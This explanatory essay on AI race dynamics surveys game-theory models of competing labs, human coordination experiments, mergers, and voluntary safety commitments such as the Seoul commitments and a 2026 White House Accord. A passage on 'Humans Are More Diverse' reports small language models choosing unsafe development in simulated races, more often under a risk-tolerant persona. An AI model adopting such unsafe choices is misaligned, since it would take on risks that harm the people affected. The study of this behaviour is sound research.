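To do this, a government needs a rule that covers every developer able to cause the harm, a way to notice when one breaks it, and a penalty larger than the gain from breaking it. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, shows why the rule must cover everyone. In a model of three competing labs, AI takes 18 months to go from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. If all three labs adopt the same limit on the share of compute they spend on making models more capable,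 this takes 69 months. If only one lab adopts the limit, its rivals slow down less, and the risk falls much less. The exact figures depend on Gan's chosen scenario, which assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed.

Voluntary commitments such as the White House Accord of September 2026, which has no penalties, do not bind labs in this sense. The American government would have some advantages if it wanted to impose binding rules. There are few leading American labs, and they use huge amounts of compute, much of it rented from a handful of large companies that could report unusual activity. China's government would have to watch many more developers, some of them in unexpected industries, though it may have more power over each one.

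Open-weight developers are easy to overlook because many are small. In August 2026, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that the White House's voluntary reviews of hacking risks covered some closed models but apparently no open ones. A government that regulates only its closed labs leaves out the developers whose models it cannot recall after release.

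Different parts of a state can also pursue conflicting policies. A regulator might order companies to pause while a military or intelligence agency continues similar work in secret. A foreign government that found out would probably treat this as a broken promise by the whole state, whatever the regulator had intended.

Labs also contain people with different aims. Executives may want to slow down while investors want a return on the billions they have spent, and investors with enough votes can replace the executives. Long-term contracts add to the pressure to keep going because they make a pause more expensive. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to use SpaceX's data centres. Anthropic would presumably still owe much of that during a pause. The contract also means that SpaceX is both a competitor of Anthropic and a supplier with an interest in its growth.

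Dario Amodei's proposal of September 2026 has three steps, as described in Cheng's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (2026). AI companies would first let outside evaluators work inside them. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek as much agreement as possible with authoritarian ones. The players in the second step are still companies, so that step would need either strong trust among them or governments willing to enforce their agreement.

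## Do more competitors make an AI race more dangerous?

In most formal models, extra competitors make an AI race more dangerous, often because each developer has less of its own to lose from an accident. The exceptions depend on what developers know about one another and on how much danger each newcomer adds. There is little experimental evidence, because the main experiment with human players used only pairs. In two of the models, most of the benefit of mergers comes from the last one, which leaves a single developer.

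### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that much of the later work builds on. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A weak team can easily win by skipping precautions when μ is small, but the result depends mainly on capability when μ is large.

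A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. Teams don't mind who wins if e is 0, and think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, two things change:

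- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Taking a win from a rival is worth s × e, because the AI works with probability s and the team then gains e. The total gain is ε × se/μ.
- Its AI becomes more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway. These have a probability of 1/n, so the loss is ε/n.

Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, so se/μ = 1/n, which gives

s = μ/(en),

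or complete safety if μ is at least en. The chance of disaster is 1 − s. With e and μ both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 1/2 and five teams choose 1/5, so the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

Adding teams reduces a team's expected loss from cutting safety but doesn't change the gain. Cutting safety raises its chance of winning by ε/μ whether it has one rival or nine. But a team with nine rivals would probably lose the race anyway, so it rarely suffers from having made its own AI more dangerous.

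Enmity and the number of teams appear in the formula only as a product, so halving the enmity among four teams helps as much as merging them into two.

### What the teams know

The effect of adding teams can reverse when each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. The table shows the chance of disaster when enmity is 0.5, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
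|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

When teams know only their own capability, only weak teams cut safety. If μ is 5, the threshold below which a team does so is 1.5 with two teams and 3 with five. The most capable team always wins in this version, so a disaster is possible only if every team is below the threshold. This happens 9% of the time with two teams and 8% of the time with five. When it does, the most capable of five teams is usually close to the threshold and therefore fairly careful. Its chance of causing a disaster is one in six, compared with one in three for the more capable of two teams.

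When everyone's capability is public, the leader is only as careful as its lead over the second-place team allows. Adding teams shrinks that lead on average, so it always increases the danger. Today's race looks closer to this case, since outsiders test new models soon after release, although labs also have stronger unreleased models. The possibility that more teams could reduce the danger is therefore a weak reason to welcome more competitors.

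In this model, only the winner can cause a disaster, however careless the other teams are, so the race is not a weakest-link game. Each team also makes a single choice and cannot watch the others and respond.

### Racing for a prize that isn't worth winning

Armstrong and colleagues leave out the money and computing power that safety requires. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models an industry with a fixed pool of resources, in which each firm divides its share between speed and safety. The more firms there are, the more of the pool goes to speed. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human mental work, then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it does.

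Suppose that in a simple contest, each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's total speed. A lone firm is already certain to win, so going faster cannot improve its chance. One of two equal firms can gain from its rival's 50% chance, and one of five equal firms can gain from its rivals' combined 80%.

In the model, reaching AGI also has a positive expected value for the winner only if the number of firms is below a critical level. With more firms, the rushed AGI is so dangerous that the expected value is negative, but the firms race anyway. Wioletta Dziuda explains in an article by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it had taken part, so the firm may as well try to win.

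For example, suppose a safe win gives the winner a payoff of 100 and the other firms nothing, while a catastrophe gives every firm −100. The chance of catastrophe is 20% with two firms and rises by 10 percentage points with each extra firm. The winner's average payoff is then 60 with two firms, 0 with five and −20 with six. But with six firms, the average payoff for each losing firm is −60. Each firm is therefore still 40 better off winning than losing, even though all six would be better off if nobody won.

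Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds a similar trap with only two players and argues that a worse catastrophe would not deter them. In the example with six firms, if a catastrophe reduced each firm's payoff by 1,000 instead of 100, winning would be worth −560 and losing −600. Winning would still be better by 40, because a catastrophe reduces the payoff by the same amount whether a firm wins or loses.

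This result depends on the assumption that somebody will deploy the technology anyway. Abraham and colleagues concluded instead that a large enough danger turns the race into a stag hunt. The conclusions differ because the countries in their model are still deciding whether to race, while Tan's players are already racing and each assumes that the other will continue. The size of the danger can therefore matter a great deal before a race begins, or while the players believe they could all stop, but very little once they have ruled that out.

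In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci show that competition can lead firms to release AI too early, but can also make them wait so they can learn from a rival's experiment.

Competition itself may also keep the number of racers small. *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2018) models a contest in which every team pays for its research but only the winner gets the prize, so only the most competitive teams find it worth entering. The model fits the few companies that can pay to stay at the frontier better than it fits the many lower-cost developers that follow some months behind and can still earn money.

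### When rivals can hold back

The models so far treat the race as a single decision. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms change speed at any time as they watch each other. These firms race when the danger is low and can keep pace with safety research when it is high. The dividing lines depend on four quantities:

- λ, the effective rate of disaster if both race
- g, the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' top speed
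- α, the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits
- β, the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them

Lasting restraint becomes possible once λ reaches (1 − g)(α − β), and an unconditional race stops being an equilibrium once λ exceeds (1 − g)α.

Faster safety research lowers both values. Suppose α is 2, β is 1 and the rate of disaster is a constant 0.3 whenever capability is ahead of safety. If safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, the values are 0.5 and 1, so the firms race. If it moves at 90% of their top speed, the values are 0.1 and 0.2, so the firms can hold back and an unconditional race is no longer an equilibrium. Holding back is easier in the second case because firms that keep pace with safety research give up only a tenth of their top speed, rather than half.

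Patience also helps if the danger grows as capability gets further ahead of safety, because firms that care more about future profits give more weight to the greater dangers later in the race.

Between the two values, firms can be stuck in a race that both would prefer to avoid. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets a short period of safety but loses its lead. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, slowing down until the rival catches up is worth 0.340 to the leader, while continuing to race is worth 0.345.

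This model has only two firms, so it cannot show how adding a third would affect the race. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a related model in which a firm that stops can never restart. If every firm immediately sees when another stops, and all know that the others are rational, the race ends at a bounded level of danger. At that level, the last firm still developing would prefer to stop. The firm before it can therefore stop safely, knowing that the last one will follow. The same reasoning works back to the first firm, so the argument extends to any number of firms.

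A larger number of firms therefore need not prevent restraint by itself. But if firms learn late that a rival has stopped, each would rather wait for the other to stop first, and if the delay is long enough, two firms may race until disaster. The same can happen if each firm doubts that the other would ever stop. With more firms, each has more rivals to watch, and more of them might refuse to stop.

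### How much do extra labs add?

Gan's model, in which three competing labs rush through a dangerous period of AI development, separates the pressures that make them hurry. Gan asks how much the danger would have to fall for a lab to accept one more month of delay. For a racing lab, the answer is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π,

where N is the number of labs and r is the cost of waiting a month for future profits. κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning the main commercial prize, and π is that prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain.

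With three labs, r is 0.25% a month, κ is 0.075 and π is 0.5, so the total is about 8.3% a month. Waiting for profits accounts for 0.25 percentage points. Another 0.5 points come from each lab ignoring the harm its speed does to the other two, and the contest for the prize adds the remaining 7.5. If a common rule moved all the labs together, nobody could gain a head start and the rule would include the harm to every lab, so only the first 0.25 points would remain.

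| Number of labs | Fall in danger needed for a month's delay | Compute spent on making AI more capable | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number, under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |
| 2, racing | 5.0% | 11% | 53% |
| 3, racing | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| 4, racing | 10.6% | 95% | 81% |

A fifth lab changes nothing further, because 95% is the most that a lab can spend in this model.

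The share of the reduction in risk that comes from removing the contest depends on whether we remove it first or second. If speed no longer helped a lab win the prize, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the way to the 6% under the common rule. If each lab instead counted the full harm of its speed but the contest continued, the chance would fall to 33%. Removing the contest after that would lower the chance to 6%, which is only 39% of the total reduction. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%.

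The order matters because the two pressures multiply. A lab that ignores two thirds of the harm it causes will accept the same danger for a third of the reward.

These calculations keep the industry's total danger at any given speed the same when a lab joins, so they show only how competition changes behaviour. If each new lab instead adds its own danger, labs may rush less as their number grows, because each has a smaller chance of winning. Total danger still rises in every case Gan tried, with up to five labs.

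Gan took the scenario's 75% from a published forecast and chose κ so that three labs would spend half their compute on research. If the dangerous period lasts less than about 13 months at full speed, no value of κ produces that result. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

### Temptation and trust

More competitors can make a race more dangerous in two ways. They can make racing more tempting even for a developer that trusts all its rivals, and they can make it harder to trust all those rivals at once.

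A small example separates the two effects. Suppose n equal labs compete for one prize. If all hold back, there is no danger and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A lab that races alone doubles its odds against each rival, so its chance of winning rises to 2/(n + 1), but it creates a risk of disaster that would destroy the prize. A lab gains by racing alone if that risk is below (n − 1)/(2n). The last column of the table assumes that each rival independently has a 95% chance of holding back.

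| Number of labs | Racing alone pays if the risk is below | Chance that all the others hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 95% |
| 3 | 33% | 90% |
| 5 | 40% | 81% |
| 10 | 45% | 63% |
| 50 | 49% | 8% |

If the risk is 30%, two labs are in a stag hunt, but a third lab turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma.

In this example, the temptation rises quickly at first and then levels off below 50%, while the chance that everyone holds back keeps falling. A third competitor may therefore matter mostly because it increases the temptation, and a tenth or fiftieth mostly because it reduces trust that everyone else will hold back.

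In the no-information model of Armstrong and colleagues, the only problem is the temptation to race. The model has a single equilibrium, in which all teams choose the same safety level, so more trust would not lead them to a safer one. In the minimum-effort game, the only problem is whether players trust one another. Laboratory results from that game therefore cannot show how strongly extra rivals would tempt an AI developer to race. Nor can Armstrong and colleagues' formula be used to estimate how many developers could learn to trust one another.

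The distinction also affects which remedies can work. A tempted developer will hold back only if the payoffs change or there are fewer racers, because reassurance does not remove the temptation.

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he answered "I think so". Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* as a sign that the firms face a problem of trust, though it is weak evidence, like other public support for a slowdown.

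### What experiments have found

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* analyses the choices of 338 people who played online in pairs. In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. After five rounds, the race had a 20% chance of ending in each round. The player in front then won a prize of 100 but risked losing everything. This risk depended on how often they had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

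The results did not support the researchers' prediction that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%. They also did not support the prediction that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices.

The clearest other pattern was that players tended to copy their rivals. When two players were level and one had just played safe, that player's odds of choosing unsafe development next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen it.

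The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker, despite the paper's title. When both players had just played safe, a player's odds of making an unsafe choice were about a quarter lower for each step they were ahead. But this was statistically significant only when the analysis controlled for each player's first choice. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe rival, the estimated odds were slightly higher for those further ahead. None of these patterns proves cause and effect.

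The experiment also did not test a shared catastrophe, because a player who took chances could lose their own winnings but not harm their rival.

The study also did not test group size, but because players copied their rivals, the effect of adding rivals may depend on whom players copy. If each rival independently plays safe 80% of the time, a player with one rival sees an unsafe move in 20% of rounds, while a player with four rivals sees at least one in 59% of rounds. Larger races could therefore become unsafe much faster if people copy their least careful rival, but one reckless player might have little effect if people copy the majority.

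*Humans Are More Diverse* did vary the number of players, but the players were AI language models. Two small OpenAI models played 180 races with three, four or five companies. The table shows how often the models chose unsafe development.

| Model | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Neither model's share of unsafe choices rose or fell steadily as the group grew. Any effect of group size was far smaller than the difference between the two models or the effect of a short instruction. In a separate test, telling the models to act as a very risk-tolerant executive instead of a very cautious one raised the unsafe share by 51 percentage points for GPT-5-nano and 98 for GPT-5.4-nano.

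Adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so the races differed in more than size. If every company played safe, each earned 0.33 a round in a race of three, earned nothing in a race of four, and lost 0.20 a round in a race of five. There were also no matching two-player races for comparison.

The models also may not have understood the game. The researchers tested another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on a two-player version. The model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and always found the right payoff for a single round. But it was right only 37% of the time when working out the current state of the race, 22% when updating that state and 17% when calculating expected payoffs.

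The model's choices also depended on labels that should not have mattered. Retelling the game as a different story changed its moves when the letter P stood for safe development, but not when Q did.

The two OpenAI models may not have made the same mistakes. But a model can make moves that look sensible without following what is happening in the race, so these results are poor evidence about whether more competitors make a race more or less dangerous.

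### Would mergers help?

Armstrong and colleagues thought encouraging teams to merge was the most useful way to reduce their number. The benefit depends heavily on how many teams remain. The table uses their no-information formula, with e and μ both equal to 1, and Gan's scenario. A lone lab in Gan's model behaves like labs under a common rule because it has no competitors and bears all the harm in the model.

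| Merger | Chance of disaster, Armstrong and colleagues | Chance of catastrophe, Gan |
|---|---|---|
| From four developers to three | 75% to 67% | 81% to 75% |
| From three to two | 67% to 50% | 75% to 53% |
| From two to one | 50% to 0% | 53% to 6% |

In both models, the last merger, which leaves a single developer, does the most good but also concentrates power the most. A single developer of the most powerful AI could charge what it liked and gain great influence over governments. If its leaders misused the technology, nobody else would have a comparable system to resist them. Outsiders would also have no rival product to help them judge the developer's safety claims. The models omit these effects because they count only accidents and the developers' own gains.

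Even a monopolist might not be careful. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm with no active rival keeps developing AI until the extra danger outweighs the extra profit, ignoring losses to everyone else.

Stopping at two developers avoids a monopoly, but it isn't clearly safe. In Polborn's earlier model of competing technologies, two competitors are usually the most dangerous number. Mergers can also increase hostility between the remaining developers. If four teams with an enmity of 0.5 merged into two national champions with an enmity of 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formula would give a 50% chance of disaster both before and after the mergers. This is a concern if governments merge their labs to beat a foreign rival.

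The case for merging is stronger if the combined firm puts its larger resources into safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on how dangerous it is reverses at the critical number of firms. UChicago Harris reports that extra resources are more likely to improve safety when there are few competitors. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of firms and then supporting those that remain. The government would then be helping companies it had just protected from competition, so it would need a way to ensure that the help went to safety.

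Large AI companies might welcome such a policy for selfish reasons. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics of government intervention expect it mainly to protect established firms and their profits. Bueno de Mesquita points out that firms may also want common rules to relieve the pressure to cut safety. Companies can have both motives, and their statements are a worse guide to those motives than whether a rule slows their own development or mainly makes it harder for others to enter.

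Some policies might reduce the temptation to race without a merger. In Gan's model, labs that immediately publish everything they learn about making AI more capable behave like a single careful lab, because none of them can get ahead. But publication would help foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, and people who want to misuse the technology. A cautious public project would add a competitor, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that it can improve the outcome in some conditions, and UChicago Harris reports that it could encourage private firms to be more careful.

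Labs could also agree to a common limit on their speed, but competition law normally discourages rivals from agreeing to do less. Gan notes that American guidance on qualifying research ventures and safety standards weighs their benefits against the harm to competition, instead of banning them outright. That leaves some room for agreements on the pace of research, as long as the companies don't also agree on prices or output.

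On this evidence, a merger that leaves three or more frontier developers would probably do little for safety, and would remove an independent check on the others. Merging all of them into one might do much more, but only if some outside body could control the resulting company. Neither kind of merger would do much about the developers that follow the leaders. If OpenAI and Anthropic merged now, the number of developers able to match a new capability within eight months would fall only from about 6–10 to 5–9.

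## Do talk, commitments and better incentives rescue large groups?

Groups of up to nine people often reach high effort when everyone can send a message, when they hear the same advice together, or when the reward for success rises for everyone. None of these remedies works every time, and a speech by one leader has done little to raise effort in large groups. AI companies have made voluntary commitments that resemble some of these remedies, but a company's rivals still have little way to check whether it keeps them.

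### Messages from everyone

Blume and Ortmann (2007), in *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, kept the payoffs of the Texas A&M experiments but let people announce their plans. Groups of nine at the University of Pittsburgh played eight rounds together. Before each round, everyone sent a number from 1 to 7 for the effort they planned to choose, and a screen showed how many people had sent each number. Nobody had to follow their announcement.

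| | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 4 | 8 |
| People who chose 7 in the first round | About 80% | About 80% |
| Groups in which most people chose 7 at the end | 0 | 6 |
| Average earnings per person | $4.44 | $7.60 |

Each person would have earned $10.40 if everyone had always chosen 7, and $5.60 if everyone had always chosen 1. The groups without messages earned less than they would have by always choosing 1.

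Messages did not raise people's first-round efforts, but they often stopped the decline that usually follows. In three of the four groups without messages, one person chose 1 in the first round and the others soon lowered their efforts. In the groups with messages, people could announce 7 again after a disappointing round, and Blume and Ortmann think people may have used the messages to negotiate.

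Two of the eight groups with messages still failed. One settled at efforts of 4 and 5, and the other fell to the lowest effort. In the worst group, people earned an average of $3.90, less than in any group without messages. Counting a group as successful when most of its members choose 7 is generous in a weakest-link game. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit note that only one of the eight groups kept its minimum at 7 throughout.

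In the first round, 86% of the people who announced 7 chose it. That is reliable enough for a pair but not for a group of nine. If the other eight members all announce 7, and each independently has an 86% chance of choosing it, the chance that they all do is only 30%. Choosing 7 instead of 6 is worthwhile only if that chance is above 50%, so each promise must be 92% reliable in a group of nine and more than 95% reliable in a group of sixteen. Most of the groups did well anyway, perhaps because people were willing to lose a few cents in one round to keep their promises believable in the next.

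### Does a promise carry any information?

The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that a listener may learn nothing from a promise to cooperate. Suppose you plan to choose 4 in the minimum-effort game. You will earn $1.00 if everyone else chooses 4 or more, but only 40 cents if somebody chooses 1. You want the others to choose high numbers, and announcing 7 might encourage them. Someone who plans to choose 1 will earn 70 cents whatever the others do, and so loses nothing by announcing 7. If people would announce 7 whatever they planned to choose, the announcement is no evidence that they will choose 7.

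One reply is that you have a reason to keep a promise to choose 7, because if the others believe you and choose 7, you do best by choosing 7 too. Economists call such a promise self-committing. Aumann wanted a promise to be self-signalling as well, meaning you would want others to believe it only if it were true.

Blume and Ortmann could test Aumann's objection because they also ran a game in which the middle effort of the nine players set the result. In that game, someone who plans to choose 4 earns most when the middle effort is 5, so they don't want to raise it to 7. An announcement of 7 therefore carries information in the middle-effort game but not in the minimum-effort game. If the objection were decisive, messages would help only in the middle-effort game.

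Messages helped in both games. Most people ended at 7 in seven of the eight middle-effort groups with messages, compared with two of the eight without. First-round promises of 7 were slightly less reliable than in the minimum-effort game, at 81% instead of 86%. The comparison between games is imperfect because the penalties differed and the players came from different universities. But it suggests that most people mean what they announce, even when they could mislead others at no cost.

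Aumann's objection fits the failures better. In the two minimum-effort groups that did badly, many people announced 7 and then chose something lower.

The objection is also more serious for AI developers. A student who chose 1 gained nothing by misleading the others, whereas a developer that secretly races gains if its rivals slow down. If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to hold back is not even self-committing, because a developer whose promise is believed does better by breaking it.

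A more formal promise may be easier to trust. Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2015), in *Coordination with Communication under Oath*, asked players in a simple coordination game to sign a voluntary oath to tell the truth before exchanging messages. Coordination increased by nearly 50%, and the messages became more truthful. Executives who answer to shareholders might feel less bound by an oath than people in an experiment.

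### Hearing the same advice together

Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit's experiment in Auckland found that a public recommendation helped groups that stayed together. It also shows that the way people receive the recommendation matters. Groups of five played five rounds without help, at an effort cost of 0.5. Everyone then received a sheet advising them to choose the highest effort and explaining that they would all earn the most if everybody did so. In some sessions an experimenter also read the sheet aloud.

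Before the advice, the group minimum was at the highest level only 1% of the time. This rose to 56% with the sheet alone. When the experimenter also read the sheet aloud, it rose to 88%, and the minimum was one step below the top in the remaining cases. Each version had only seven or eight groups, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference is large.

People who only had the sheet knew that everyone else had the same one, but they might still worry that another player had not read it, or that another player had the same worry. Reading it aloud made the advice common knowledge, meaning that everybody had heard it, knew that the others had heard it, knew that the others knew this, and so on.

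Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit describe a similar result from an earlier experiment by Ananish Chaudhuri, Andrew Schotter and Barry Sopher, who used groups of eight. After ten rounds, each player wrote advice for a successor in the next group and later received a payment equal to the successor's earnings. The advice led to high effort only when every member of the new group received all of it and heard it read aloud.

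When the Auckland experimenters reshuffled the groups after every round, even advice read aloud was not enough. A bonus announced aloud did work. It paid each member 50 cents, on top of the usual 85 cents, whenever all five chose the highest effort. When the experimenters only handed out written notices of the bonus, it did no better than the advice.

### Bonuses that start a recovery

To recover, a group that has already failed needs several people to raise their effort at once. *A Change Would Do You Good* (Brandts and Cooper, 2004) tested whether a better reward could make this happen. Students in Barcelona and Cleveland were put into fixed groups of four, called firms. Each "employee" chose how many hours of a 40-hour week to spend on a task, and the lowest number chosen in the firm determined everyone's bonus. Each extra hour cost an employee 5 units, and each extra hour on the group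 minimum paid every employee 6, so the effort cost was 5/6, or about 0.83.

After ten rounds, the minimum was zero in 45 of the 58 groups. Brandts and Cooper then raised the bonus from 6 to 8, 10 or 14 in 48 of the groups, which lowered the effort cost to 0.63, 0.5 or 0.36. Ten rounds later, 33 of the 48 had a higher minimum than before. The average minimum stayed flat in the ten groups whose bonus remained at 6.

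Larger increases did not work better than smaller ones. Among the groups that had been at zero, all four members reached the highest effort in 8 of the 14 that got a smaller increase and in 7 of the 24 that got the largest. The nc rule would not predict these recoveries, because nc was still above 1 after the increase (between 1.4 and 2.5).

Brandts and Cooper conclude that the bonus increase acted mainly as a signal to move together. Groups tended to recover when several members raised their effort sharply straight away and more cautious members followed. In groups whose bonus did not increase, the experimenters also stopped the game and announced the bonus again. People in these groups tried a little harder for a few rounds, but never enough to raise the average minimum effort. A fresh start therefore seems to work only if payoffs improve at least a little.

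The improvement often outlasted the higher bonus. When Brandts and Cooper later cut the bonus in 19 groups, 10 kept the same minimum. In the groups whose bonus returned to 6, the average minimum fell sharply but stayed above its original level. Waiting twenty rounds instead of ten before raising the bonus made the recovery slightly weaker.

However, 11 of the 38 groups that had been at zero and received an increase were still at zero ten rounds later. The experiment also used groups of four in which players could see each member's effort, so it does not show that a small bonus would rescue a group of sixteen.

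AI company leaders called for slower progress in September 2026 after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about threats to humanity, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The warning gave the companies a shared signal but did not change what a company would earn or lose by slowing down, so it was more like announcing the same bonus again than raising it.

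### One leader's appeal

A leader can also give everyone the same signal. In the experiments in *The Illusion of Leadership* (Weber, Camerer and colleagues, 2001), players stopped after two or three rounds to hear a randomly chosen participant urge the others to choose the efficient action. Small groups then did well and large groups did badly, much as they would have without a speech.

Weber and colleagues found that participants wrongly attributed the difference between small and large groups to the quality of the leaders. Observers of the AI industry could make the same mistake by blaming an executive for failing to bring about a slowdown that the number of competitors had made very difficult.

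It is not clear why a speech failed when the advice read aloud in Auckland succeeded. The Auckland groups had only five members, who could see one another's efforts, and the advice came from an experimenter instead of a fellow player. Any of these differences could have mattered.

Leading by example should be more convincing than a speech, because followers can see that at least one person has already chosen high effort. Dong and colleagues compared leaders who suggested an effort with leaders who chose theirs first, using Brandts and Cooper's payoffs from before the bonus increase. Neither kind of leader rescued groups that had already failed, although effort rose briefly. About 30–40% of new groups avoided falling to the lowest effort.

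Dong and colleagues also asked followers how they would respond to every choice the leader might make. A sizeable minority would have chosen the lowest effort whatever the leader did. One such follower makes high effort a waste for everyone else, so a leader who chose higher effort would not have earned more.

Anthropic has long presented itself as this kind of leader. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top" in which the company shows that responsible practices are possible and market pressure leads others to adopt them. For example, he asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then often take more interest in it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that this often helps, but objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence and that this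 encourages others to do the same.

Rivals are most likely to copy a practice that helps a company recruit staff or win customers. They have less reason to copy a delay that costs them revenue.

### Competition between groups

People may also try harder for their own group when it has a rival. In *The Potential of Social Identity for Equilibrium Selection*, Chen and Chen cite an experiment by Gary Bornstein, Uri Gneezy and Rosemarie Nagel in which competition between groups raised effort.

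Chen and Chen's own experiment suggests that a sense of belonging can help even without a contest. They divided students at the University of Michigan into red and green groups, then had them play in pairs for 50 rounds at an effort cost of 0.75. The colours alone had no clear effect. But some groups first used an online chat to work out who had painted two pictures. When their members played with one another, they chose efforts about 24 units higher than people without a group did, on a scale 60 units wide.

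Part of this may have come from players meeting the same people more often, since each had only five possible partners within a group but eleven without groups. Players also always interacted in pairs, so the result does not show that loyalty can keep a large group coordinated.

Competition between groups would improve AI safety only if the groups competed on safety. Rivalry with China might bring American labs closer together, but a contest over capability gives them a shared reason to go faster.

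### Watching and committing

Messages and speeches leave people unsure whether others will do as they say. Deck and Nikiforakis (2011), in *Perfect and imperfect real-time monitoring in a minimum-effort game*, removed much of this doubt by letting players watch one another's choices as they made them. Almost all groups reached the highest effort when everyone could see everyone else. But watching did not help when players formed a circle and could see only their immediate neighbours. A player who saw both neighbours choosing the highest effort still could not tell whether the rest of the group was doing the same.

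Commitment can make promises even more reliable. *A Road to Efficiency through Communication and Commitment* (Avoyan and Ramos, 2023) tests a system in which people talk while gradually committing themselves to what they said. In theory, players should then reach only the efficient outcome. In the experiment, the system raised earnings and led to more efficient results than several kinds of non-binding talk.

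The timing of a commitment matters because high effort is costly only when others fail to match it. If everyone can watch the promises build up, and can withdraw until all of them become final, a refusal still stops the group from reaching 7, but nobody loses money by having offered it. This gives AI developers a reason to agree on limits before they pay for the computers that will train the next model, since a delay costs more once the machines are standing idle.

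### What AI companies have promised

AI companies have tried several times to coordinate through talk and commitments, but no attempt has yet combined messages from every important developer with checks that all the others can see.

| Arrangement | Who speaks | Who can check | If one company does not comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first, each about its own plans | The public can read the plans, but each company largely decides what outsiders may test | No penalty except criticism |
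| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six companies, with the US government | Auditors hired by the companies | No penalty in the accord |
| OpenAI's proposal, November 2026 | OpenAI, with a reply from Anthropic | Not settled | Not settled, because the labs have not agreed on any limits |

At a summit in Seoul, the companies promised to publish plans setting out which risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. The signatories included Zhipu, the Chinese developer now called Z.ai, so the promises came from more than one country. But each company set its own limits in its own terms, as if every player in the laboratory had announced a number on a different scale, so it was hard to tell which company had promised the least.

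The White House Accord has firmer dates. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may have to start work before they have a common standard to check against. The accord includes no Chinese developer.

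The results of Deck and Nikiforakis suggest that it matters who sees the auditors' findings. If each auditor reports only to the company that hired it, the other five companies still have to guess. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to let outside evaluators into their offices, with access badges and company laptops. These evaluators could learn a great deal about one lab, but this will reassure its rivals only if the evaluators can share their findings with them or the public. Companies would want to keep technical secrets out of such reports, so the evaluators might publish only whether a lab had kept a particular promise.

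OpenAI's proposal is meant to give labs a common scale. The Next Web reported that the company's head, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. OpenAI suggested measuring progress by how well a model predicts text.

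In a reply that Anthropic published on 4 December, Jared Kaplan offered to work with OpenAI but argued that this measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also warned that it would push labs towards other kinds of training that it captures poorly. If so, a lab could keep its promise on paper while its models became more dangerous. The limits would then create false confidence, which may be worse than open doubt.

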